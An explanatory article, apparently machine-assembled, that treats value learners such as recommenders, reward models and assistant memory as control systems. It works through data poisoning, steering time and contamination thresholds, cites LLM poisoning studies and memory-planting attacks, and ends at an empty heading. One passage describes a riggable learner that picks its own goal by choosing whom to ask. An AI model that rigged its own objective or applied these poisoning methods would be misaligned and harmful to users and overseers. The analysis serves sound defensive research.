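# Steering what a model learns about its users' preferences: value learning as a controllable dynamical system

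## What does it mean to steer a value learner?

Value learning is the study of AI systems that infer what people want from data instead of following goals a programmer wrote in advance. The *Value Learning* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, credits Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" with proposing an agent that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood. Nate Soares took up the problem in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he worried that machines act as programmed even when the program fits human intentions badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divided the problem into two steps, first learning from a user's feedback what to achieve and then training a system to achieve it.

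Some researchers use the term "value learning" narrowly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. More broadly, a value learner is any system that estimates what a user or group prefers and updates the estimate as data arrive. Value learners in this broader sense are very common.

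A video site's recommender is a value learner. It keeps a profile of each viewer, which you can picture as a list of numbers, one per topic. When a viewer finishes a cooking video, her number for cooking goes up, and when she skips one, it goes down.

A reward model is another value learner. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use many such comparisons to fit a model that gives higher scores to answers it predicts people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on this procedure, Lambert points out that human preferences are both what developers try to model and the source of the training data.

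The third example is an assistant that keeps notes about its user. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, mostly saved notes when the user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, in which a background process reads past conversations and rewrites the notes without being asked. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

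Each new item of data changes a value learner a little, so anyone who chooses some of the items can influence what it ends up believing. Steering a value learner means choosing inputs to bring it to a particular belief, called the target belief. The target may be one exact state or a set of acceptable states.

### The learner as a system under control

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of getting a system where one wants it by choosing what goes in. Its usual subjects are aircraft, power grids and chemical plants. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, put a learning system in the aircraft's place and an attacker at the controls. His formulation has these parts:

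- The *state* s is everything the learner carries from one step to the next: weights, a user profile, a probability distribution, a stored memory.
- An *input* u is one item of data that changes the state, such as a click, a rating, a comparison, a message or a document.
- The *update rule* f turns the present state and an input into the next state: s′ = f(s, u).
- The *allowed inputs* are the ones the attacker can actually supply. A star-rating form takes one to five stars and nothing else.
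- The *running cost* g(s, u) is what each input costs the attacker. It often measures how far a doctored item departs from the genuine item it replaces, since large departures take effort and attract attention.
- The *final cost* G(s) measures how far the last state falls short of what the attacker was after.

Starting from a given state s₀, the attacker picks n inputs to make this total as small as possible:

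G(sₙ) + g(s₀, u₀) + g(s₁, u₁) + … + g(sₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁)

The final cost can express quite different goals. It can be infinite everywhere except at one exact model, or it can grow with distance from that model. It can also be zero across a whole region, such as every state in which a particular product scores above some threshold. An attacker with this last goal doesn't care about the rest of the profile, so more final states are acceptable.

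The state has to contain everything that affects the next step. One of Zhu's examples is a bandit learner, which repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a reward, and keeps an average for each option, roughly as a recommender does when it tries out categories on a new user. Zhu includes the number of rewards for each option in the state as well as the average, because that number determines how far a new reward moves the average. If an option has averaged 0 over 9 rewards, a reward of 1 lifts the average to 0.1, but after 99 rewards it lifts the average to only 0.01. Similarly, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) note in *Controllable AI* that the usual algorithms for training large models keep running averages of past corrections, which belong to the state along with the weights. They also describe a generative model as a set of nested loops, in which the weights change most slowly and the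 context of a conversation changes at every exchange. A single chatbot therefore has more than one state to steer, since training data affect the weights and messages affect the context.

Most current models learn by gradient descent, which fits Zhu's scheme without any forcing. After each training item the algorithm shifts the weights w a little in the direction that would have reduced the error on that item:

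w′ = w − η∇ℓ(w, item)

Here ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. The weights are the state, the training item is the input, and the right-hand side is the update rule. Suppose a learner predicts a viewer's rating of a video as wa, where w is the learner's weight and a measures how much cooking the video contains. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the recorded rating y, the update is w′ = w − η(wa − y)a. With w = 0.2, a video that is all cooking (a = 1), a recorded rating of 1 and η = 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 too low and the new weight is 0.28. The person who entered the rating raised the weight by 0.08 and could have calculated that change beforehand.

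With many other models, a developer collects a dataset and finishes training before releasing the model. Zhu treats this as a control problem with a single step (n = 1). The whole dataset is one input, and the entire training run is the update rule f. Training may involve millions of gradient steps, but they are all part of f because the attacker cannot act between them. The problem can still be hard, because the attacker has to search among all the datasets they could produce and work out what training on any candidate would yield. Control theorists have paid little attention to one-step problems, so there may be few ready-made methods to borrow.

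Zhu acknowledges that treating everything as a control problem does not by itself produce efficient solutions, that the update rules of real learners are usually highly nonlinear, and that attackers often don't know those rules fully. The approach is still useful because it turns vague worries about manipulation into questions with definite answers.

### Whether, how soon, and for how long

The reachable set is all the states that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from a given start, either within a given number of steps or with no limit on steps. A learner is controllable if allowed inputs can take it from any state to any other, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, an assistant that adds notes but never deletes them can reach any collection of notes from a blank page. It is not controllable, because once it has a note, no input leads back to the blank page.

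In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) define the same two notions for conversations with generative models, but they track a measurable property of the output, such as its length or formality, instead of the internal state a control engineer might track. They found controllability "surprisingly fragile", varying a great deal with the model and the task. Steering a system successfully once, from one starting point, is weak evidence that it can be steered to any target.

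Steering time is the smallest number of inputs that brings the learner to the target belief. Zhu's formulation minimizes steering time if each input has a cost of 1 and the final cost is infinite everywhere except at the target. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) poses the problem this way and looks for the shortest training sequence from one model to another.

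That assumes the attacker supplies every input, but other people usually supply data too. The contamination fraction is the share of the learner's inputs that the attacker controls. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) model it as the probability ε that the learner receives the attacker's item instead of an honest one at each step. They have in mind a large population of people giving feedback, a few of them hostile. A small fraction can still be many items, since 1% of a million ratings is 10,000.

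Arguments about manipulation tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether any allowed inputs lead to the target belief, that is, whether the target is in the reachable set. The second is how soon they get there, since a reachable target may still need more inputs than any real attacker could supply. The third is whether the belief lasts once the steering stops. The first two answers don't settle this, because a controllable learner may not stay at the target after it is steered there. A recommender that keeps learning from genuine clicks may drift back, while a model trained once on a doctored dataset keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

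Published measures of harm don't always match these questions. For example, Bose and colleagues score an attack by its average effect over an unlimited run in which the attacker never stops. This measures how much damage a permanent attack can do, but not how fast the damage occurs or what remains after an attack ends.

### A learner with one number

A learner that holds a single number is enough to try all of this on. Let x, between −1 and 1, be its estimate of how much a user likes one kind of content, with −1 for strong dislike and 1 for strong liking. Each signal z, from a click or a skip or a rating, also lies between −1 and 1. The learner then moves a fixed fraction h of the way from its estimate to the signal:

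x′ = (1−h)x + hz

The step size h is between 0 and 1. If h = 0.1 and the estimate is −0.5, one signal of 1 changes the estimate to 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35.

In control terms, x is the state, z is the input, and the allowed inputs are the numbers from −1 to 1. The rule is the gradient step for the cooking videos with a held at 1. It is also the simplest version of a learner that Bose and colleagues analyze, without the extra terms they add as defenses. Because h never changes, the hundredth signal moves the estimate by the same fraction of the gap as the first, whereas the bandit learner's steps shrink as ratings accumulate. We can add a contamination fraction ε by having each z come from the attacker with probability ε and from the user otherwise. Real recommenders are more complicated, but we can work out this learner's reachable set, steering time and way of forgetting by hand.

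### Attackers who plan and attackers who watch

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the learner ends up with beliefs the attacker wants. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), most of these attacks are static, meaning the attacker fixes all the false data before learning starts. An adaptive attacker watches the learner and chooses each input in response. Control engineers would call the static plan open-loop and the adaptive one closed-loop.

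In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) argue that learners fed by a stream of user data, as in online shopping, are especially vulnerable to attack because an attacker can easily tamper with items before they arrive and then see the effect. Their attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and all the data so far, but not future data. The attacker may want to pull the learner toward a chosen model, drive it away from a good one, or make it misbehave only on special examples.

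Watching the learner doesn't help an attacker who supplies every input and knows the starting state and the update rule, if nothing is random. That attacker can compute every later state in advance, so a fixed script does as well as a responsive one. Watching can help when honest data arrive unpredictably between the attacker's inputs, or when the attacker is unsure of the update rule and has to learn it by probing. Most deployed systems are like this. Bose and colleagues let their attacker see the learner's whole history. They admit this may look unrealistic, but they want a certificate, which is a proved bound on how far any attacker within stated limits can move the learner. A bound that holds against an all-seeing attacker also holds against one that sees less.

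### Who does the pushing

"Attacker" is the standard word for whoever chooses the inputs, and it is often the wrong one.

Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts by outsiders to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants, through web links that carried instructions the user had not written. Where many people's feedback trains one shared model, other users can also influence what it learns, and they need only an account to do so.

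Users also steer value learners, constantly and mostly legitimately. Someone who skips a run of videos to clean up her feed is steering the recommender. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT users can open a summary of what the system has stored about them and correct it. A value learner that nobody could steer would be useless because it couldn't learn from its user. Any defense therefore has to distinguish between sources or kinds of input rather than block all steering.

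A value learner can also steer itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already trying to score well on it. Its example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so a child who knows all this and wants a high score asks the mother. Nobody supplies false data, but the child determines which goal it learns by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If the parents were certain to agree, asking either would only reveal a fact about the world, and the choice of parent would not affect the goal.

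The same mathematics describes good teaching. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose data that bring a learner to a known target, and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats data poisoning as a special case of it. The paper places applications on a scale from "angelic", such as personalized education, to "adversarial", such as poisoning. It also shows how choosing examples well reduces the number a learner needs. Suppose a learner must find a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It needs on the order of 1,000 random labeled examples, but only about 10 if it can choose which examples to have labeled, because each label then halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the cutoff needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. An attacker who can attach any label also needs only two to make the learner settle on a false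 cutoff.

Honesty doesn't separate teachers from attackers, because a teacher sometimes has to supply false data, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Many learners shrink their estimates toward zero to avoid overreacting to noise. Suppose a learner that shrinks with strength 1 should learn that y equals x, a slope of 1. Given a single true example, x = 1 and y = 1, it settles on a slope of 0.5. To get it to the correct slope with one example at x = 1, the teacher has to report y = 2.

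## Which beliefs can chosen data produce?

For the learner with one number, a little algebra gives the whole reachable set. Let each signal lie anywhere between −B and B, and let an attacker supply all of them. Starting from x₀ and applying the update rule x′ = (1−h)x + hz over and over gives, after T signals,

x_T = (1−h)^T x₀ + h z_T + h(1−h) z_{T−1} + … + h(1−h)^{T−1} z₁

The first term is what remains of the starting estimate. The weights on the signals add up to 1 − (1−h)^T, so the attacker gets the highest estimate by sending B every time and the lowest by sending −B every time. The reachable set after T steps is therefore an interval centered at (1−h)^T x₀ with half-width B(1 − (1−h)^T). The attacker can reach any point in it by repeating one well-chosen signal.

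With h = 0.1, B = 1 and a starting estimate of −0.5, one signal can move the estimate anywhere from −0.55 to −0.35. Ten signals can move it anywhere from −0.83 to 0.48, and twenty anywhere from −0.94 to 0.82. Given enough signals, the interval covers any number strictly between −1 and 1, so the learner is controllable on that range. The estimate never reaches −1 or 1, because each signal closes only a fraction of the remaining gap.

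The step size h affects how soon the attacker reaches a target, but not which targets are eventually reachable, which depends on B. For example, if a site clips every signal to between −0.5 and 0.5, an estimate that starts inside that range never leaves it. Limiting users to a few discrete ratings matters less. With five possible star ratings, there are at most 5^T sequences, so the attacker can reach only separate points rather than every value in an interval, but the gaps soon become negligible when h is small.

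### When honest people supply the rest

Now let the attacker supply each signal with probability ε, and let the honest signals average m. On average, the learner is then moving toward a blend of the two sources. Its long-run average estimate is

(1−ε)m + ε × (the attacker's average signal)

and since the attacker's average has to lie between −B and B, the long-run average has to lie between (1−ε)m − εB and (1−ε)m + εB.

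Suppose the user mildly likes cooking videos, with m = 0.5, and B = 1. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the signals can push the average estimate no lower than 0.5 − 1.5ε, however long the attack lasts. With a tenth of the signals, the attacker can lower it to 0.35. Making the learner neutral takes a third of the signals, and lowering the estimate to −0.5 takes two thirds. Watching the learner doesn't help the attacker, because no signal can be lower than −1.

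These numbers depend heavily on B. To bring the average down to x*, an attacker needs a share of at least (m − x*)/(m + B). If the site accepted signals down to −10, the share needed to reach −0.5 would drop from two thirds to under a tenth.

The limit also applies only to the average, while the estimate itself fluctuates. Suppose the estimate is 0.35 and the attacker has a tenth of the signals. With h = 0.1, the attacker needs ten signals in a row to push it below −0.5, a chance of one in ten billion. With h = 0.5, the attacker needs only two in a row, a chance of one in a hundred. The long-run average is the same in both cases, so a system that acts on its estimate at every moment needs a small h as well as a small ε.

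Some systems ignore unusual signals as a defense against manipulation. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a learner that uses this defense to detect intrusions in web traffic. It keeps a running center of the traffic it has seen and accepts only new points within a radius r of that center. An attacker who supplies all the data can still move the center any distance by placing each point at the edge of the accepted region, because the region moves with the center. An attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the data can shift the expected center by at most ν/(1−ν) radii. Each false point moves the center outward by the same amount, while honest points move it back by an amount that grows with its displacement, and the two effects balance at this limit. The limit is about 0.05 radii for an attacker who supplies 5% of the data and a full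 radius for one who supplies half.

For the cooking example, a filter that accepts signals within 0.3 of the current estimate would cut the damage from a 10% attacker from 0.15 to about 0.03, provided all the honest signals pass. But as the center drifts, the filter may start to reject honest points, which removes the force pulling the center back. Kloft and Laskov also analyzed a version that reloads a safe state once the filter rejects more than a set share of honest points. With that limit at 1%, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can shift the center by at most 0.063 radii.

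### More than one number

When a learner has several weights, the available inputs may not be able to move them all independently. Suppose a recommender predicts ratings from two features, how much cooking and how much travel a video contains, with weights w₁ and w₂. The gradient step from the one-weight case now moves both weights along the video's feature vector a, its pair of values for cooking and travel. If every video on the site mixes the two subjects equally, a is always a multiple of (1, 1). Each rating then raises or lowers both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A learner that starts at (0.3, −0.1) will keep a gap of 0.4 whatever ratings anyone enters. If the site adds one video that is all cooking, with a = (1, 0), the attacker has two independent directions and can move each weight separately.

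Controllability requires the feature vectors of the available inputs to span the whole space of weights. This rank condition is not sufficient, because capped ratings still confine the weights to a bounded region. One-sided inputs, such as a like button with no dislike button, limit control further. According to *Constructive reachability for linear control problems under conic constraints* (2024), a linear system that passes the ordinary test for controllability has to meet an additional condition when its inputs are constrained, and if the inputs have to be positive, even reachable targets take some minimum time to reach.

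Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the calculation with partial contamination to models with any number of weights, trained on honest and false data together. Training can come to rest at the target weights only if the average gradient there is zero, since otherwise the next step would move the weights away. Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore ask whether the false data's gradients can cancel the honest data's at the target, given the attacker's share of the data. For the one-number learner, this gives the same interval and the same two thirds as before.

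Which beliefs chosen data can produce depends heavily on the type of model. In least-squares regression with no limit on the data, an attacker who controls any share of the data above zero can reach any target, because a single extreme item can have as large a gradient as the attacker likes. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, the pull of a false item in the direction of the target weights can't exceed about 0.28. An item that already fits the target well has almost no gradient, and one with small feature values has little effect, so the pull is strongest between these extremes. If the honest data pull back with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one false item for every two honest ones, or a third of all the data. If the honest data instead pull outward, toward larger weights in the same direction, any share above zero is enough.

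Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a small logistic regression with two weights. They chose target weights that get every test item wrong, and their attack cut accuracy from 100% to zero exactly when the ratio of false to honest data passed the predicted value. Below the threshold, no choice of false data can produce the target weights, but this guarantee covers only that one target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses the same bound to estimate how much false data an attacker needs to change a model's answer on one item.

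An attacker who can't reach an exact target can still do a lot of damage. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the threshold formula showed that reaching one set of target weights would take 1.15 false items per honest one. This formula is for two classes, but Lu and colleagues found it a better guide than the weaker bound they could prove for ten. With only 3 false items per 100 honest ones, too few to reach the target, the same attack lowered the model's accuracy by 23 percentage points, from 92%. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, so an attacker who does so may still miss the target.

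### Beliefs about what kind of user this is

Instead of keeping a score, a learner can keep a probability for each of several types of user and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The convenient quantity to track is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two types. When an input z arrives, the learner adds a fixed amount:

new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + log [P(z | A) / P(z | B)]

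Here P(z | A) is the probability that type A produces z. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, and their effect doesn't fade with time.

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) works through a case with two types. The learner expects type A to produce numbers scattered around −1/4 and type B numbers around 1/4, both with variance 1/2. An input x then adds −x to the log-odds of A. If inputs must lie between −d and d, n of them can move the log-odds by up to nd in either direction. With d = 1 and even starting odds, three inputs of −1 raise the probability of A to 95%. Unlike the one-number learner's interval, which stops widening at the limit B, this one widens without limit as n grows, so the attacker can reach any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

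When some of the data are honest, this learner has a tipping point, whereas the one-number learner's estimate shifted in proportion to the attacker's share. Suppose the user really is of type B, so that honest inputs average 1/4 and lower the log-odds of A by 0.25 each on average, while an attacker sends −1, which raises them by 1. The two effects balance when the attacker supplies a fifth of the inputs. If the share is slightly lower, the learner becomes ever more certain that the user is of type B, and if it is slightly higher, ever more certain of type A.

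If a type has a prior probability of zero, no data can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to assign zero priors only to logical impossibilities, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. A designer could use zero priors as a defense, ruling out beliefs that nobody should be able to instill, but the learner would then never recognize a real user of an excluded type.

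With three or more types, reachability depends on which inputs are on offer. Suppose a recommender considers three kinds of viewer: cold ones, who like 20% of cooking videos, lukewarm ones, who like 50%, and keen ones, who like 80%. The only inputs are likes and skips. Consider the ratio

P(lukewarm)² / [P(cold) × P(keen)]

Each like or skip changes the ratio of the squared probability of lukewarm to the product of the probabilities of cold and keen. Both multiply it by 0.5² / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.56, so it can only go up. If the learner starts from equal probabilities, the ratio starts at 1. No sequence of likes and skips can then make the learner believe that the viewer is 45% likely to be cold, 45% likely to be keen and 10% likely to be lukewarm, because the ratio would have to fall to about 0.05. An attacker can convince this learner that the viewer is cold, keen or lukewarm, but not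 that the viewer has strong feelings of an unknown kind.

Three types give two independent log-odds, so a belief is a point on a plane and each kind of input is an arrow that moves the point. The attacker can use an arrow as often as they like but can't reverse it. To reach every belief, they need arrows that can be combined in positive amounts to give every direction. *Simple Complexity Analysis of Simplified Direct Search* (2014) proves a test for this, which is that the origin must lie strictly inside the shape with the arrowheads as its corners. That takes at least one more arrow than there are dimensions, which *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) gives as the size of a minimal positive basis. Three types therefore need at least three kinds of input, so a like and a skip are not enough.

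A form that offers one, three or five stars can fix this. Suppose each type gives its favorite rating 60% of the time (one star for cold, three for lukewarm, five for keen) and each of the other two 20% of the time. Each rating then triples the weight of one type relative to the other two. One one-star rating and one five-star rating make the probabilities 43%, 14% and 43%, close to the belief that was out of reach before. The attacker can only add whole ratings, so it usually can't hit a target exactly, but it can always get within a fixed distance of it in log-odds.

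Many Bayesian learners consider a continuum of types instead of a short list. Zhu shows that for a large class of them, the data affect the belief only through certain sums and the number of items, so very different datasets can produce identical beliefs. For a learner that tracks the sum and the sum of squares, the items 0, 1 and 2 have the same effect as any other three items whose sum is 3 and whose squares sum to 5. The number of items can only grow, so these learners, like the assistant that never deletes a note, are not controllable. After three likes and one skip, two more skips can bring a learner to an even estimate, but it can never again be as unsure as it was at the start.

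### Learners that respond to another player

The attacker so far feeds data to the learner directly. In many settings, the attacker is instead one participant in an interaction, such as a trader facing pricing algorithms, and can influence the learner only through ordinary moves. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, showed exactly when such a participant can steer a single learner anywhere.

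Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is a family of learning rules. The learner keeps a running total of the payoff each of its n actions would have produced so far. It then assigns each action a probability, favoring those with high totals. A penalty called a regularizer discourages putting all the probability on one action. A recommender that shows several categories in changing proportions can work this way, with viewers' responses as the payoffs.

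The other player, called the controller, has m actions and plays them in a mix u. A table A, with one row for each learner action and one column for each controller action, lists the learner's payoffs. In continuous time, the totals y grow at the rate Au. Only differences between the totals affect the learner's mix, so Zhang, Du and Dong subtract each column's average from its entries, which gives the table P_H A, and follow the centered totals. Each mix in which every action has positive probability corresponds to exactly one set of centered totals, so steering the learner's behavior is the same as steering these totals.

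Their theorem says that the controller can take the learner from any such mix to any other if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The controller has a fully mixed neutralizing strategy, a mix u₀ that uses all of its actions and gives every learner action the same expected payoff (Au₀ = k**1** for some number k, where **1** is a column of ones).
2. The rank of P_H A is n − 1.

While the controller plays u₀, the learner stays where it is. The controller can then push the totals either way by playing some action slightly more or less often than u₀ does. u₀ has to use every action because the controller can't reduce the frequency of an action it never plays. If no such u₀ exists, some weighted combination of the totals can never decrease, and the controller can't reach any target that needs it to. The rank condition, from the cooking and travel example, requires pushes in all n − 1 independent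 directions. It fails, for instance, if two categories always earn identical payoffs, because the controller then can't change the gap between their totals.

Rock-Paper-Scissors passes both tests. Give the learner 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw:

| Learner plays | Controller plays Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

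Playing each action a third of the time is neutralizing, and the rank is 2, as three actions require. Suppose the learner uses the entropy regularizer, which makes it play each action in proportion to e raised to that action's total. The learner starts with an even mix, and the target is for it to play Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter each. The controller plays Rock 33%, Paper 10% and Scissors 56% of the time for one unit of time. Rock's total rises by 0.46 and the other two fall by 0.23 each, which produces the target mix. The controller then returns to playing evenly, and the learner's mix stays the same for as long as it does so.

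Zhang, Du and Dong break this with a single change to the table, raising the learner's payoff when both sides play Scissors from 0 to 3. The rank is still 2, but the only neutralizing strategy is now two thirds Rock, one third Scissors and no Paper. After centering, the row for Rock is (0, −1, 0), so Rock's total relative to the average falls whenever the controller plays Paper and otherwise stays the same. The entropy learner, starting from an even mix, therefore never plays Rock more than a third of the time, whatever the controller does, and the target from the unmodified game is unreachable.

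The lukewarm viewer was out of reach for the same reason. Bayes' rule has the same form as the entropy learner, with log-likelihoods as payoffs. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, a model from biology in which types that do better than average spread through a population. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches Bayes' rule to the replicator equation term by term. The entropy learner also follows this equation, so the theorem covers a Bayesian learner that receives its evidence in many small pieces, with types of user in place of actions. No mix of likes and skips leaves the log-odds among cold, lukewarm and keen unchanged, so the first condition fails.

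Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, addressed the converse question of which games an entropy learner could be playing as a Bayesian. They found that the payoffs can serve as log-likelihoods only if some fully mixed strategy of the opponent equalizes the exponentials of the payoffs. With two actions, this amounts to the first condition for steering, so a Bayesian learner with two types that predict different behavior is always steerable by someone who can supply every kind of input. With three types, the two conditions are no longer equivalent. For example, the recommender with only likes and skips is Bayesian but not steerable.

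With several learners, each move by the controller affects all of them, and each learner's payoffs may depend on what the others are doing. Zhang, Du and Dong give two sets of conditions, either of which is enough for controllability, though a system may be controllable without meeting either. In the first, the controller has one fully mixed strategy that neutralizes every learner at once, whatever mixes they are playing. In the second, the learners cycle when the controller plays all its actions equally often, so a controller that overshoots can wait for them to come back.

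Both sets also include a more general rank condition, which counts the directions the controller can produce by alternating its pushes. A driver who can't move a car sideways can still park it in a tight space by combining steering with going forward and back. Similarly, in one of their examples, a controller with two independent pushes steers three learners with two actions each. This works because the third learner's payoffs depend on where the first two are, and a loop of pushes that returns those two to their starting points leaves the third somewhere new.

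These results assume continuous time and a controller that knows the payoff table and the learner's rule and current state. They concern reaching a mix, not profiting from it. Zhang, Du and Dong cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can in general compute near-optimal play for profit against a standard learner of this kind.

### Steering with payments

Paying the learners changes the payoff table itself. In the modified game, no move by the controller could raise Rock's relative total, but a small payment to the learner for playing Rock would raise it immediately. Steering is trivial with unlimited money, so the interesting question is how much it has to cost.

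Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study where a mediator who watches a repeated game can steer the players by paying them. They assume much less about the learners than the FTRL result does, requiring only that each player's average regret shrink toward zero over time. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. The mediator's target has to be an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

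Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose B, 0.5 if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, and the players currently choose A. The mediator offers each player a small bonus α for choosing B, plus 1 more if the other player chooses A. Choosing B now earns 1 + α whatever the other player does, while choosing A earns at most 0.5. Players with vanishing regret must therefore move to B. Once both choose B, the mediator no longer pays the extra 1 and pays each player only α.

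Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that in games where everyone moves once and simultaneously, the mediator can make α smaller as the number of rounds T increases, so that the average payment and the average distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). With 10,000 times as many rounds, the average payment is ten times smaller. The total payment must still grow, because under any fixed budget, players who ignore the payments lose only a fixed amount. That loss becomes negligible per round, so they can return to A and still have vanishing average regret.

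The two kinds of steering reach different targets. A controller who meets the conditions for FTRL can bring the learner to any interior mix, even one that isn't part of any equilibrium, but has to keep playing the neutralizing strategy to hold it there. The mediator can steer a much wider range of learners, but only to equilibria if its payments shrink to zero over time. Payments alone can't reach some of those equilibria. If the target equilibrium requires players to randomize, the mediator may also have to advise them which action to take each time.

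Steering also depends on what the mediator can observe. In games with several stages, a mediator who sees only the moves played, and not what players would have done elsewhere, can't always succeed with a fixed cap on each payment. If the cap can rise slowly with T, steering is possible again, but average payments and distance from the target shrink only as T^(−1/8). *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) removes the assumption that the mediator knows the game. Its mediator faces a very large population and must pay agents to explore so it can learn the rules and the agents' own rewards while steering them. The total shortfall from the best achievable behavior still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as does the total paid beyond what offsets the agents' losses from following the target. This result requires the agents to have low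 regret over every stretch of time, not just over the whole run.

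## How fast can a learner be driven to a target?

Finding the steering time is a minimum-time control problem, in which the attacker wants the shortest allowed sequence of inputs that ends at the target belief. To lower the one-number learner's estimate, the attacker should send −1 every time, since no other sequence of the same length lowers it further.

Each signal of −1 multiplies the distance between the estimate and −1 by 1 − h. Suppose h = 0.1 and the learner's estimate for a viewer who mildly likes cooking videos is 0.5. To bring it to −0.5, the attacker has to cut the distance from 1.5 to 0.5, a third of its original size. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ about 0.31, this takes 11 signals. In general, the steering time from x₀ down to x* is the first whole number at or above

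log[(x₀ + 1)/(x* + 1)] / −log(1−h)

More extreme targets take longer to reach. From the same start, reaching an estimate of −0.9 takes 26 signals, and reaching −0.99 takes 48. The number of signals is also roughly inversely proportional to the step size. With h = 0.01, reaching the original target takes 110 signals instead of 11.

### Constant steps and shrinking steps

Many learners don't use a constant step size. If a learner keeps a plain average of its signals, as the bandit learner does for each option, the nth signal closes only 1/n of the gap. After n honest signals averaging 0.5, k signals of −1 change the average to (0.5n − k)/(n + k). This equals −0.5 when k = 2n, so the steering time grows with the learner's history:

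| Honest signals so far | Steering time, constant h = 0.1 | Steering time, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 2,000,000 |

An attacker gains nothing by reaching the constant-step learner early, but should get to the averaging learner as soon as possible.

The step size also determines how fast the effect fades. Suppose the attacker stops at −0.5 and honest signals of 0.5 resume. The constant-step learner loses a tenth of its remaining error with each signal and is back within 0.05 of the truth after 29. To hold the estimate at −0.5, the attacker would have to keep supplying two thirds of the signals. The averaging learner recovers much more slowly. It needs another 570 honest signals to get back within 0.05 if the attack came after 10, and 57,000 if it came after 1,000.

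If the steps shrink fast enough, early signals permanently affect the estimate and some targets become unreachable. For example, suppose the step size h starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% after every signal. An attacker who sends −1 forever, starting from an estimate of 0.5, can lower it only to about −0.46. Honest users who arrive late cannot correct the estimate either.

Experiments on language models agree with the basic relation between step size and steering time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, with 10,000 examples each and various constant step sizes. Smaller step sizes required more poisoned examples to instill the unwanted behavior.

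Fading is less reliable in large models than the one-number learner suggests. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on poisoned data for three passes, then on an equal amount of clean data for another three, and the planted behavior remained. One possible reason is that clean data correct a false belief only if they bear on it. In the recommender with separate weights for cooking and travel, ratings of pure cooking videos never change the travel weight, so no number of them would correct it if it were wrong.

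With a constant share of false signals, the one-number learner's average error levels off, but in other learners the damage can keep growing. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of late training in which a small share of false data pulls the weights away from the values they would have with clean data, by an amount that grows as a power of training time.

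### Reversing a confident belief

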